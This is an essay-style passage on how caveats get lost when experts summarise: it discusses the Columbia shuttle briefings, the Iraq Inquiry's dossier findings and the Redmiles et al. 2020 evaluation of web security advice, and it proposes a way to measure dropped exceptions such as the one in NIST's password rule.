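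Before the Columbia disaster, foam hit shuttles that returned safely, but nobody examined the briefings on those flights as closely as the briefings on Columbia's final flight. We therefore can't say whether Columbia's managers received an unusually poor summary or a typical one.

Knowing the outcome also makes the crucial caveat easier to identify. The last line of the Columbia slide looks decisive now, but the engineers had many uncertainties to report and couldn't know which would matter. The Iraq Inquiry says that its conclusions about the dossier "do not rely on hindsight" because they draw on documents from the time. This defense of the comparison is fair, since anyone with access to both texts could have made it in 2002, but it doesn't show that the dossier is typical of how governments summarize intelligence.

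The selection of cases is also uneven because official inquiries rarely investigate small losses from too much caution, such as a needless delay or an unnecessary repair. Inquiries can uncover errors in both directions, since the missing caveats made managers too relaxed about Columbia but made Iraq look more dangerous than the evidence justified. But an average over inquiries would give too little weight to caveats whose loss makes people overcautious.

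### What studies of security advice measure

Studies of computer security advice can avoid this problem by collecting advice whether or not it led to a failure. Redmiles and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, identified 374 different recommendations in 1,264 online documents. They had 1,586 users and 41 security professionals evaluate the recommendations. They measured whether people could understand the advice, whether they thought they could carry it out, and whether it seemed effective.

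The study found that the main problem was a lack of priorities. The professionals considered 89% of the recommendations effective, and they put 118 of them among the top five things they would tell users to do. This gives writers a reason to leave out exceptions. Readers already have no good way to choose among the 374 recommendations, and adding one exception to each would bring the list to 748 items.

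But none of the three measures shows whether a recommendation has lost a condition. The study assessed the advice that reached the public and didn't compare it with the underlying technical standards, so it doesn't show what share of the conditions the advice kept.

The evidence on lost caveats in security advice is thin. Some short versions of NIST's password rule keep the exception for compromised passwords and others drop it, but a few examples from one rule can't show how common the loss is. For a better estimate, researchers could list the main instructions, scope conditions and exceptions in several standards, then check how many of each appear in a random sample of advice based on them. The hardest part would be matching the advice to its source. A press release usually identifies the paper it describes, but a web page of security tips may name no standard, or may have copied its advice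 from another page that had already dropped the exception.
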